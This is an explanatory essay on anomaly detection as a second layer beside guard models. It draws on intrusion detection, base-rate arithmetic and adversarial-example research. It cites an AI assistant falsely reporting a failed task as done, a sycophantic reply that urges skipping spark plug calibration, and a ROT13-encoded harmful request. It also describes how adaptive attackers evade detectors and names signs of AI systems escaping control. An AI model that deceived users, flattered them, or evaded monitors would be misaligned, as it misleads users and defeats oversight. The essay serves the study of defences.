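# Anomaly detection as a second layer of defence in AI systems

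## Anomaly detection as a second layer: terms and basic measures

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that depart from a model of normal operation. Banks use it to find fraud, engineers use it to find failing machines, and security teams have long used it to find intruders on computer networks. Security teams usually run it alongside a detector that looks for matches to known attacks. The same pairing is possible in AI systems. Developers who deploy a language model often add a guard model, a classifier that checks whether the language model's input or output is safe. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, describes the usual form, in which the guard model checks prompts and responses against set risk categories and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Those categories come from harms that people have already thought of. An anomaly detector flags whatever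 departs far enough from normal behaviour, so it may catch something the guard model was not trained to recognise.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The language model issues a function call, a structured command to another program, and the call returns an error. The model then tells the user that the task is on the list. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate what a second detector could add.

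The request travels along the primary path, the route from an input through the model and the primary detector to an output or action. The user's message enters the language model, the model calls the to-do program, the program returns an error, and the model drafts its reply. Here the guard model is the primary detector, the first check on the path, trained to recognise known bad patterns. In its training data, function calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe", so it scores this conversation as safe too and, on its own, would let the false reply through. The anomaly detector has no label for this deception either, but it compares the conversation with a stock of ordinary ones, none of which contains a failed function call, and flags it as different. The system can then block the reply or send the conversation to a person for review.

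This division of labour often fails in practice. The combined monitors that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, caught fewer than 3 per cent of failures of this type, though they did far better on some others.

### Two questions

A guard model's score measures how well an example matches what is known to be bad, whereas an anomaly detector's score measures how closely it resembles what we have seen before.

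Kumar and Spafford (1994), in *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, already separated misuse detection, which looks directly for behaviour that someone has described as bad, from anomaly detection, which looks for anything outside normal behaviour. Misuse detection is also called signature detection, where a signature is the known bad pattern that a case has to match. According to Kumar and Spafford, its main weakness is that it is of little use against attacks nobody has described yet. A guard model is more flexible than a list of signatures because training lets it generalise from its examples to similar cases, but this generalisation probably becomes less reliable the further a case is from those examples.

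An anomaly detector also learns from examples, called its reference set, which its builders take to be normal. A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data used to build a model or detector, so the term means little unless that data is specified. For example, a conversation in Swahili is out-of-distribution for a detector whose reference set is entirely in English, but ordinary for one whose reference set includes Swahili.

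Being unfamiliar is different from being harmful. Kumar and Spafford list the four possible combinations and hold that each has a nonzero probability. In the table below, "familiar" means close to the anomaly detector's reference set.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | The anomaly detector misses it. The primary detector catches it only if it resembles a known bad pattern. | The anomaly detector catches it. The primary detector catches it only if it resembles a known bad pattern. |
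| **Harmless** | The anomaly detector passes it. The primary detector passes it too, unless it happens to resemble a bad pattern. | The anomaly detector flags it wrongly. The primary detector passes it, unless it happens to resemble a bad pattern. |

The table is idealised, since real detectors make mistakes in every cell. It shows that a second layer could help in the cell for harmful and unfamiliar cases, but only with those that resemble no known bad pattern, because the primary detector already catches the others.

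The drawback is false alarms, which appear in the cell below. Kumar and Spafford describe an employee who only uses the computer from nine to five. Late-night activity on that account is anomalous and might be an intrusion, but it could just as easily be the employee working to a deadline. The Swahili conversation is a similar case. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers check such alarms and add the harmless cases to the reference data, so that they no longer count as unfamiliar.

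Harmful cases that look familiar are harder to deal with. Kumar and Spafford point out that an intruder can often reach a forbidden end through a series of actions that are not anomalous individually. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it, will try to produce such cases. If the detector keeps updating its definition of normal behaviour from recent activity, the attacker can also behave slightly oddly for long enough that the odd behaviour becomes part of the norm. So although updating removes false alarms, someone needs to verify what goes into the reference set.

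### What a detector can watch

An anomaly detector can only flag a departure in something it measures. In an AI system, it might measure the inputs, the outputs, or the internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. It might also track the sequence of actions an AI agent takes, or an account's whole record over days or weeks.

Anomalies appear in only the input or only the output more often than one might expect. One example collected by Feng and colleagues is a harmful request in ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet. The input is plainly unusual, but the reply is a numbered list in ordinary technical prose, and a detector that read only replies might find nothing odd in it. In another example, a user asks an ordinary question, whether it is all right to install spark plugs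 without making sure they are calibrated. The assistant praises the user's "sharp mind" and practical approach at length, and recommends skipping the adjustment. A detector on the input cannot catch this, because only the model's behaviour is unusual. The detector has to examine the response, preferably together with the prompt, since a reply that suits one question may be very strange as an answer to another.

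For whole accounts, the usual method is to build a profile. Kumar and Spafford describe several kinds of measure that can go into one:

- the rate of activity, such as the number of logged events per minute
- the mix of activities, such as the share of file accesses among all events
- the spread over categories, such as how often a user logs in from each location
- plain quantities, such as the amount of processor time used

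Profiles like this need little storage and are quick to update, but they ignore the order of events. A user who reads a confidential file and then connects to an outside server produces the same counts as one who connects before reading the file, but only the former could be sending the file out. To tell the two apart, the detector has to model the sequence of events.

What a detector monitors also determines how soon it can detect an anomaly. It can score an input before the model responds, but it can detect a pattern across an account only once the account has a history, and by then some of the harm may have happened.

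### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most anomaly detectors produce an anomaly score, a number for how unusual a case is. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. Guard models often work the same way internally, with a probability of harm instead of an anomaly score.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 80 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Four quantities describe the result, and they are easy to confuse.

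- The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad: 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent.
- Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags: 80 in 100, or 80 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 99 in 9,900, or 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad: 80 in 179, or about 45 per cent.

Most alarms here are false even though the false positive rate is only 1 per cent, because that rate is a share of all benign cases, not of all alarms. Precision falls further as attacks become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

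Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, and never lowers either. Primary detectors face the same trade-off. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available guard model, describes how a classifier that relies too much on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also refuses harmless users, while a permissive one lets unsafe requests through. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector, because any detector can reach 100 per cent by flagging everything.

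Researchers often compare detectors by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. Feng and colleagues score a set of safe conversations and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of them score above it. Recall is then the share of harmful conversations that score above the same threshold. This convention is sensible, but it has a particular weakness for anomaly detectors. The safe conversations used to set the threshold come from the same source as the training data, so they are familiar as well as harmless, and the 1 per cent rate is measured only on them. If users begin to write in a new language, the false positive rate on the new traffic could be many times higher at the same threshold.

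### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity is a natural anomaly score for text. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *i*. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if every token had a probability of one tenth, it is 10. Higher values mean that the model found the text harder to predict. To make an anomaly detector out of this, Feng and colleagues train a language model to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and then measure its perplexity on new ones.

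Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it is better suited to detecting text that is odd throughout than a long, ordinary conversation with one strange line. For example, a conversation of 100 tokens in which 95 have probability one half and five have probability one in a thousand has a perplexity of about 2.7. A conversation in which every token has probability one third has a perplexity of 3, so it counts as more anomalous even though none of its tokens is very surprising.

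Mahalanobis distance applies to anything that one can write as a list of numbers, such as an account's profile or a network's activations. It measures how far a point lies from the mean of the reference set, in units that reflect how much the reference set itself varies:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the mean of the reference set and *Σ* is its covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of *Σ* are the variances of the individual quantities, and the other entries measure how each pair of quantities varies together.

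Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the two quantities are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at an ordinary distance of 4 from the mean. With no correlation, the formula divides each squared deviation by its variance, adds the results, and takes the square root. This gives √(16/4) = 2 for (4, 0) and √(16/1) = 4 for (0, 4). The first quantity has a standard deviation of 2 in normal operation, so a value of 4 is two standard deviations from the mean, while the same value in the second quantity is four standard deviations away. A threshold of 3 would flag (0, 4) and pass (4, 0).

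Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between measurements. Suppose that the number of requests an account makes and the amount of data it downloads each have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, with a correlation of 0.8, so that busy accounts usually download a lot. An account at (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.1. An account at (1, −1), with many requests and little data, has a distance of about 3.2, even though each of its values is only one standard deviation from the mean.

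Kumar and Spafford give a simpler method for profiles, a weighted sum of the measures' squared abnormality values. If each abnormality value is a deviation from the mean, and each weight is one over the variance, this sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance for uncorrelated measures. They add that real measures may well depend on one another. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix account for this dependence.

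With language models, the list of numbers is usually a set of activations. Feng and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the final-layer activations from safe conversations, then score each new conversation by how far its activations are from that distribution. Because the score depends only on the activations, two kinds of conversation that the network represents in nearly the same way will get nearly the same score, even if they look very different to a reader.

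### Two ways to arrange the detectors

A developer who has a primary detector and an anomaly detector still has to decide how to connect them. Researchers in medical testing have studied this choice closely, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main options.

In a parallel arrangement, both detectors examine every case and either can raise an alarm. Suppose that among 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless cases, the guard model flags 60 harmful and 100 harmless ones, and the anomaly detector flags 40 and 200. Together they flag between 60 and 100 of the harmful cases, depending on how often both miss the same case, and between 200 and 300 of the harmless ones. The pair cannot have lower recall or fewer false alarms than either detector alone. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the pair's precision tends to fall, though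 not always. A softer version adds the two scores, with a weight on one of them, and sets a single threshold on the sum, so two moderately high scores can raise an alarm together when neither would alone.

In a serial arrangement, the second detector examines only the cases that the first selects. If an alarm requires both to flag a case, the same two detectors would raise alarms on at most 40 of the harmful cases and at most 100 of the harmless ones. This arrangement removes false alarms and saves work, which helps when the second check is slow or expensive. But Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when the first test misses a case, the second is never used, however good it is.

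The order matters a good deal for novel harm. If the guard model comes first and selects the cases, the anomaly detector never examines what the guard model passed, so it cannot catch what the guard model missed. If the anomaly detector comes first, an unfamiliar attack reaches the second check, but a check that looks only for known bad patterns will find no match and may clear it. In 2004 Tombini, Debar and colleagues combined the two kinds of detector in series to protect web servers, and sorted events into normal, intrusive and "unqualified". Unqualified events match no known attack, but the system cannot recognise them as safe either, so someone has to decide what to do with them.

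## Intrusion detection in computer networks

Computer security has run the two kinds of detector together for longer than any other field. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), traces the proposal to combine them to two papers from 1988, when intrusion detection was less than ten years old. The anomaly detector owes most to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesised that people who exploit a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, and that the abnormal use will show in its audit records, the log entries the system writes as people work.

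Denning's model keeps a profile of how each user normally behaves. A thief with a stolen password may log in at odd hours or browse directories that the account's owner never opens. One of her statistical rules records the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the number of logins in a day, and flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values can lie that far from the mean, whatever the distribution. For *d* = 4, the rule flags at most 6.25 per cent of normal values, as long as the user's habits stay the same.

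Users' habits change, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modelled programs instead of people in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They chose programs that run with full administrative rights, because these can do the most damage and each has a limited and fairly stable range of behaviour. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or obtain memory.

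### Learning and scoring a sequence of calls

Forrest and colleagues explain their method with a trace of eight calls, which we can take as the whole of a program's normal behaviour:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here "mmap" maps a file or a block of memory into the program's address space, and "getrlimit" asks how much of some resource the program may use. The detector slides a window of four calls along the trace. For the first call in each window, it notes which calls came one, two and three places later. At the end of the trace the table of normal behaviour looks like this:

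| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Now the program runs again, and this time the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

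The detector checks every pair of calls up to three places apart and finds four that are missing from the table. The first "open" has another "open" three places later, and "read" has an "open" two places later. The new "open" has another "open" directly after it and "getrlimit" two places later. Every call in the new trace is familiar by itself, so the mismatches come only from the order.

The anomaly score is the number of mismatches divided by the number of pairs checked. For a trace of *L* calls and a lookahead of *k* places, the number of pairs is

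$$k\left(L-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

With *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, this gives 18 pairs, so the score is 4/18, or about 22 per cent. A longer trace with the same change would score much lower, because the four mismatches would be a smaller share of the total.

### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages through it, varying features such as length, content and forwarding, and obtained a combined trace of more than 1.5 million calls. With a window of six calls, the table of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. The table's small size matters because an anomaly detector would have nothing to flag if a program produced every possible sequence in normal use.

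They then scored several attacks, some harmless programs, and a forwarding loop, in which two email accounts keep forwarding a message to each other. The scores for a window of six were as follows.

| Trace, scored against sendmail's table | Share of pairs that mismatch |
|---|---|
| Successful attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Successful attack through the logging system, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
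| Forwarding loop (an error, not an attack) | 1.8% |
| Successful attack through a command-line option | 4.1% |
| A detailed directory listing (a different, harmless program) | 32.1% |

The detector found some trace of every attack without having a description of any of them, which is a good result for such a simple method. However, the forwarding loop scored higher than one of the successful attacks and some runs of another, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also flag the loop. A loop is not an intrusion, though operators might want to know about it because it can slow a machine down. The harmless directory listing scored far higher than any attack, but it would not cause a false alarm in practice because each program is checked against its own table.

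The experiments also left the false positive rate unknown. Forrest and colleagues added mismatches from normal messages to the table until none remained, so normal mail was guaranteed to score zero. They said they still wanted to study a mail server in regular use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, took a step in this direction by collecting normal behaviour from programs in a live user environment as well as from artificial tests.

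Some intrusions do not change the sequence of system calls. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account, for instance, and suggested that user profiles could cover this case. More generally, intruders can imitate normal behaviour, which limits what any anomaly detector can catch.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson estimates how low the false positive rate needs to be for a small hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day the site produces 1,000,000 audit records and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

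Bayes' rule turns the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f* into the precision, the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{intrusion}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are intrusions and raise an alarm. The second term of the denominator is the share that are harmless but still raise an alarm. Almost all cases are harmless, so *f* is multiplied by 1 − *b* = 0.99998, while *r* is multiplied by only 0.00002.

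The odds that an alarm is real are the odds of an intrusion before the alarm, about 1 to 50,000 here, multiplied by *r*/*f*, the ratio of recall to false positive rate. For two in three alarms to be real, the odds must be 2 to 1, so *r* must be about 100,000 times as large as *f*. Even a detector with perfect recall then needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

The next table applies the formula at several false positive rates. Following Axelsson, it counts every ten audit records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

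| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Recall has little effect on precision here. Raising it from 70 to 100 per cent increases precision by less than half, while a tenfold cut in false positives multiplies precision several times, until most alarms are real. The bottom row shows the false-positive rate at which Feng and colleagues compared their monitors for language models. At this site, that rate would produce a thousand false alarms alongside two intrusions. Denning's mean-and-deviation rule would need a *d* of more than 316 for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee the rate in the top row, although real data usually produce fewer false positives than the bound allows.

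The figures are even worse for a second layer. If a signature detector already catches one of the two daily intrusions, an anomaly detector with perfect recall adds only one real alarm a day but still raises as many false alarms as before. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about half of the alarms that only the anomaly detector raises are real. At 1 in 1,000, about one in a hundred is. As the primary detector improves, fewer attacks are left for the second one to find, so the second one needs a lower false positive rate.

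Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. So the precision of 58 per cent in the top row may already be too low.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors in one study from 1993 had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Two learned detectors that used system-call traces came close to the target, as did the best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency, though he was unsure how far any of these results would generalise. In the DARPA evaluation, the signature detectors' recall fell sharply on previously unknown attacks, which shows why people kept working on anomaly detection.

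The requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on the scenario, and Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective. He assumes that each intrusion affects only one event, but grants that someone using a stolen account might affect many more. If that person accounted for 1,000 of the day's 100,000 events, the base rate would be 1 per cent, and about 91 per cent of the alarms from a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would be correct. I think the argument is therefore weaker against detectors that can gather evidence about an account over time than against those that judge each event in isolation.

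### Why operators made little use of it

Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection had so few users despite its many research successes. Almost all the systems that operators ran were signature detectors, even though machine learning was doing well in areas such as spam filtering and product recommendation. Sommer and Paxson thought intrusion detection was a harder problem for several reasons.

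Errors matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies a great deal, even on a single network over a few hours, so a detector encounters plenty of harmless behaviour that is new to it.

They also stressed that unusual traffic is not necessarily malicious. The operator has to judge whether each alarm is an attack, often without any explanation of what made the traffic unusual. With a signature, the operator at least knows which attack to look for.

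Their last complaint was that organisations rarely share network data, because it contains private information, so researchers kept testing on a few old and partly artificial datasets. Axelsson had already raised a related concern about the DARPA tests. The attacks changed between training and testing, but he suspected that the background traffic did not. If so, the tests would have understated the rate of false alarms.

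These problems have partial answers. Sommer and Paxson did not reject anomaly detection, but advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to study their detectors' mistakes by hand. The system-call method is an early example of how a narrow scope helps, since the behaviour of one mail program varies much less than that of a whole network. Axelsson wrote that proving detectors cannot reach the required standard would take as much work as showing that they can. Neither answer solves the problem that unusual activity and malicious activity are different things. A lower false positive rate makes this problem less burdensome but does not remove it.

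### What analysts say about alarms

Large organisations now send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the network and investigates possible intrusions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) describe the platforms these teams use as staying up to date with the latest security feeds.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. They were more evenly split on missed attacks, with five saying their tools often miss events and six disagreeing. The sample was small and not random, and the survey measured opinions rather than error rates.

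Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres and found that the term "false positive" covers two kinds of alarm. Sometimes there was no security event. More often, according to the interviewees, the alarm was correct but had a legitimate explanation (a "benign trigger"). For example, a tool may correctly report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation has chosen to keep because an older system depends on it. This might help explain why an earlier study, which Alahmadi and colleagues set out to examine, found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

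A benign trigger can match a signature perfectly, so signature detectors also add to the load of alarms. An anomaly detector placed beside them adds its alarms to a queue that may already be too long. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of Target, an American retailer that lost customers' card data in 2013. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same, because they do not trust the alarms enough to let an automatic response interrupt the business.

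In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. At one minute per alert, even the lower figure would take 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts came from successful attacks. Another 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were benign triggers. Precision is about one in 10,000 if only successful attacks count as bad, but more than one in four if failed attempts count too. These figures cover all the centre's network alerts, so they are not an error rate for anomaly detectors, but they suggest that Axelsson's worry about precision was realistic.

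The same data offer some support for running anomaly detection on the alerts themselves. Yang and colleagues found that rare or abnormal patterns among the alerts could help isolate the ones connected with real attacks. An anomaly detector used this way sorts the existing queue instead of adding to it. But as in any serial arrangement with the primary detector first, it cannot find an attack that raised no alert.

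Security specialists have begun to apply this experience to AI systems, where alarm counts for agents raise the same difficulty. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The experts preferred fairly specific signs, such as a system that does far more than its task requires or applies very sophisticated methods to a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues consider inhuman speed a low-value sign because it is easy to mimic. The preferred signs are still departures from normal behaviour, but each comes with a reason to suspect that something is wrong, which Sommer and Paxson found missing from a bare anomaly score. According to Bollinger and colleagues, nobody has yet tested these signs against a confirmed case of an AI system escaping control, so their false positive rates are unknown.

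## Detecting adversarial inputs to classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) describe a handwritten 1 that a classifier reads as a 7 after small changes to the pixels, though a person still sees a 1. (A DNN, or deep neural network, is a neural network with many layers.) In a talk about the same work, they showed a well-known case from 2015 in which a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after a faint pattern of noise was added. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the output and use this to find a pattern that makes the network mislabel the image.

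"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after small changes to its pixels. Guard models are classifiers too, so attackers could alter a harmful input in a similar way to get it past one. The guard model's own confidence wouldn't be a reliable warning, but a separate anomaly detector might still flag the altered input and reject it. This seems easier than classifying the input correctly, because the detector only has to detect that something is wrong with the picture and doesn't have to identify the panda.

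### Comparing the layers of a network

Raghuram and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in the activations at every layer of the network. Their detector first runs a reference set of labelled images through the network and stores each layer's activations.

When a new image arrives, the detector finds the *k* reference images with the most similar activations at a given layer, and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts with the usual ones for images that the network puts in the same class:

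$$T=\sum_{i} k_i \log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is the number of neighbours from class *i*, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the share that normally comes from that class. Suppose that images labelled "gibbon" usually have 90 per cent gibbons and 10 per cent pandas among their neighbours at some layer. An image with nine gibbons and one panda among its ten neighbours has a *T* of 0. An image with three gibbons and seven pandas has a *T* of about 10.3, which suggests that the network treats it as a panda at this layer even though it finally labels it a gibbon.

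A value of 10.3 may be extreme at one layer and common at another, so the detector converts each *T* into a p-value, the share of normal images with a value at least as high. It then combines the layers using Fisher's method, which multiplies their p-values. For example, p-values of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01 at three layers give a product of 0.0002. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, which is doubtful for layers of the same network. Raghuram and colleagues also describe an alternative that allows for dependence.

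The detector repeats the calculation for every other class the image might really belong to. A panda image altered to be classified as a gibbon should look unusual for a gibbon but fairly normal for a panda, so the anomaly score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' combined p-values. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Image that the network labels "gibbon" | Combined p-value as a gibbon | Combined p-value as a panda | Anomaly score |
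|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary gibbon | 0.4 | 0.001 | −6.0 |
| An unaltered panda that the network gets wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A panda that an attacker has altered | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 7.3 |

With more than two classes, the detector uses the most plausible alternative.

Raghuram and colleagues compared this method with five others on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs, and it did best in almost all their tests on adversarial examples. They also designed an adaptive attack, which looks for a small change to an image that gives it neighbours from the wrong class in all the layers. The detector still did well, although one of the other methods had a higher average precision on house numbers. For images of entirely new kinds of object, it did worse than a method based on Mahalanobis distance, which had the advantage of training on examples of outliers. Work published later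 that year gave strong reasons to doubt the results for adversarial examples, so these comparisons are now mostly of historical interest.

### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the classifier and the detector as a single system that either labels an input or rejects it, so its result applies to any kind of detector.

The theorem requires a measure of how much an attacker has changed an input. For images, a common measure is the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 8/255 means that no value has changed by more than 8.

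The system is robust on a clean input *x* up to a distance *e* if it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within *e* of *x*. The requirement to accept *x* rules out a system that rejects everything.

Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to *e*/2. Given any input *z*, the new classifier searches all the points within *e*/2 of *z*, including *z* itself, for one that the original system accepts. It then copies that point's label. The proof that this works is short:

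1. Suppose an attacker changes *x* into *z*, and the distance between them is at most *e*/2.
2. The search cannot come up empty, because *x* is within *e*/2 of *z* and the system accepts *x*.
3. The search may find some other accepted point, *w*. Since *w* is within *e*/2 of *z*, and *z* is within *e*/2 of *x*, the distance from *w* to *x* is at most *e*.
4. The original system never gives a wrong label to a point within *e* of *x* unless it rejects it. It accepted *w*, so the label of *w* is correct.

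This holds for every clean input on which the original system is robust. If the system is robust up to 8/255 on 90 per cent of images, the new classifier is robust up to 4/255 on at least 90 per cent. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was robust on about 79 per cent of images at 4/255 without extra training data. A claim of 90 per cent for a detector at 8/255 therefore implies a large advance in classification.

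The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender writes every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proves a converse. A classifier robust up to *e*/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to *e* by rejecting any input within *e*/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. The option to reject therefore lets a system withstand changes about twice as large, but no larger. However, the new detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier is not robust.

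### Why the search is impractical, and why the theorem still matters

Nobody could run the new classifier in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to 9<sup>3072</sup> images to search. There are cleverer methods than checking them all, but with a neural network, none is guaranteed to find an accepted point.

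One objection is that a good detector implies only a good classifier that needs too much computation to be usable. Tramèr replies that this classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, standard adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones. He does not claim to prove that more computation would not help. If it would, a very good detector could exist without any breakthrough in practical classification.

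Some evidence for Tramèr's view comes from certified defences, which provide a mathematical guarantee for each input counted as robust. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he considered reached 39 per cent at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33 and 32 per cent. The results match closely, though Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful here because extra computation clearly can help to certify a classifier.

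### The audit of published detectors

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

Raghuram and colleagues' detector was one of the 12. On CIFAR-10, the underlying network got 5 per cent of clean images wrong, and the detector missed up to 19 per cent of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of up to 20 per cent. Even if these errors never overlap, the system is robust on at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56 per cent of images. The attacks changed images by a distance of up to 4, measured this time as the square root of the summed squared changes. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on only 10 per cent of images at a distance of 2.

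Their result on handwritten digits was even less plausible. The attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker can often replace one digit with a normal image of another, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

The audit does not prove that any particular detector fails. Tramèr had to treat success against the attacks in each paper as success against all attacks, and he thinks this is where most of the claims went wrong. Most of the papers tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and the others probably used adaptive attacks that were too weak. Many published detectors have failed once attackers adapted to them.

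Researchers now test detectors more often against attacks designed to evade them. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper about transferring detectors from one network to another, includes attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. *Learning to Verify* (2026) compares several detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own anomaly score, and sets the threshold to reject 5 per cent of clean images. This is a fairer test, but a 5 per cent false positive rate would still be very high for a busy system.

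### Larger changes and weaker attackers

The theorem covers attackers who can make only small changes to an input but always find one that works if it exists. Real attackers may make larger changes, and they may fail to find a small change that works.

Step 3 of the proof relies on the fact that two short distances cannot add up to a long one. Some kinds of change, such as a sticker that an attacker puts on a road sign, have no measure with this property. Researchers usually measure such a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

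The option to reject can help a great deal with inputs that are nothing like the training data. The training data may not determine the correct label for such an input, so a classifier that has to answer can only guess. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system which may abstain can keep both its errors and its rejections of normal inputs low, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the system chooses the test inputs freely. However, the method works only for classifiers of limited complexity, and it needs to see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis on the same problem, argues that both abstaining and seeing the test inputs are necessary. A guard model that has to answer each request as it arrives has no batch of future requests to examine first.

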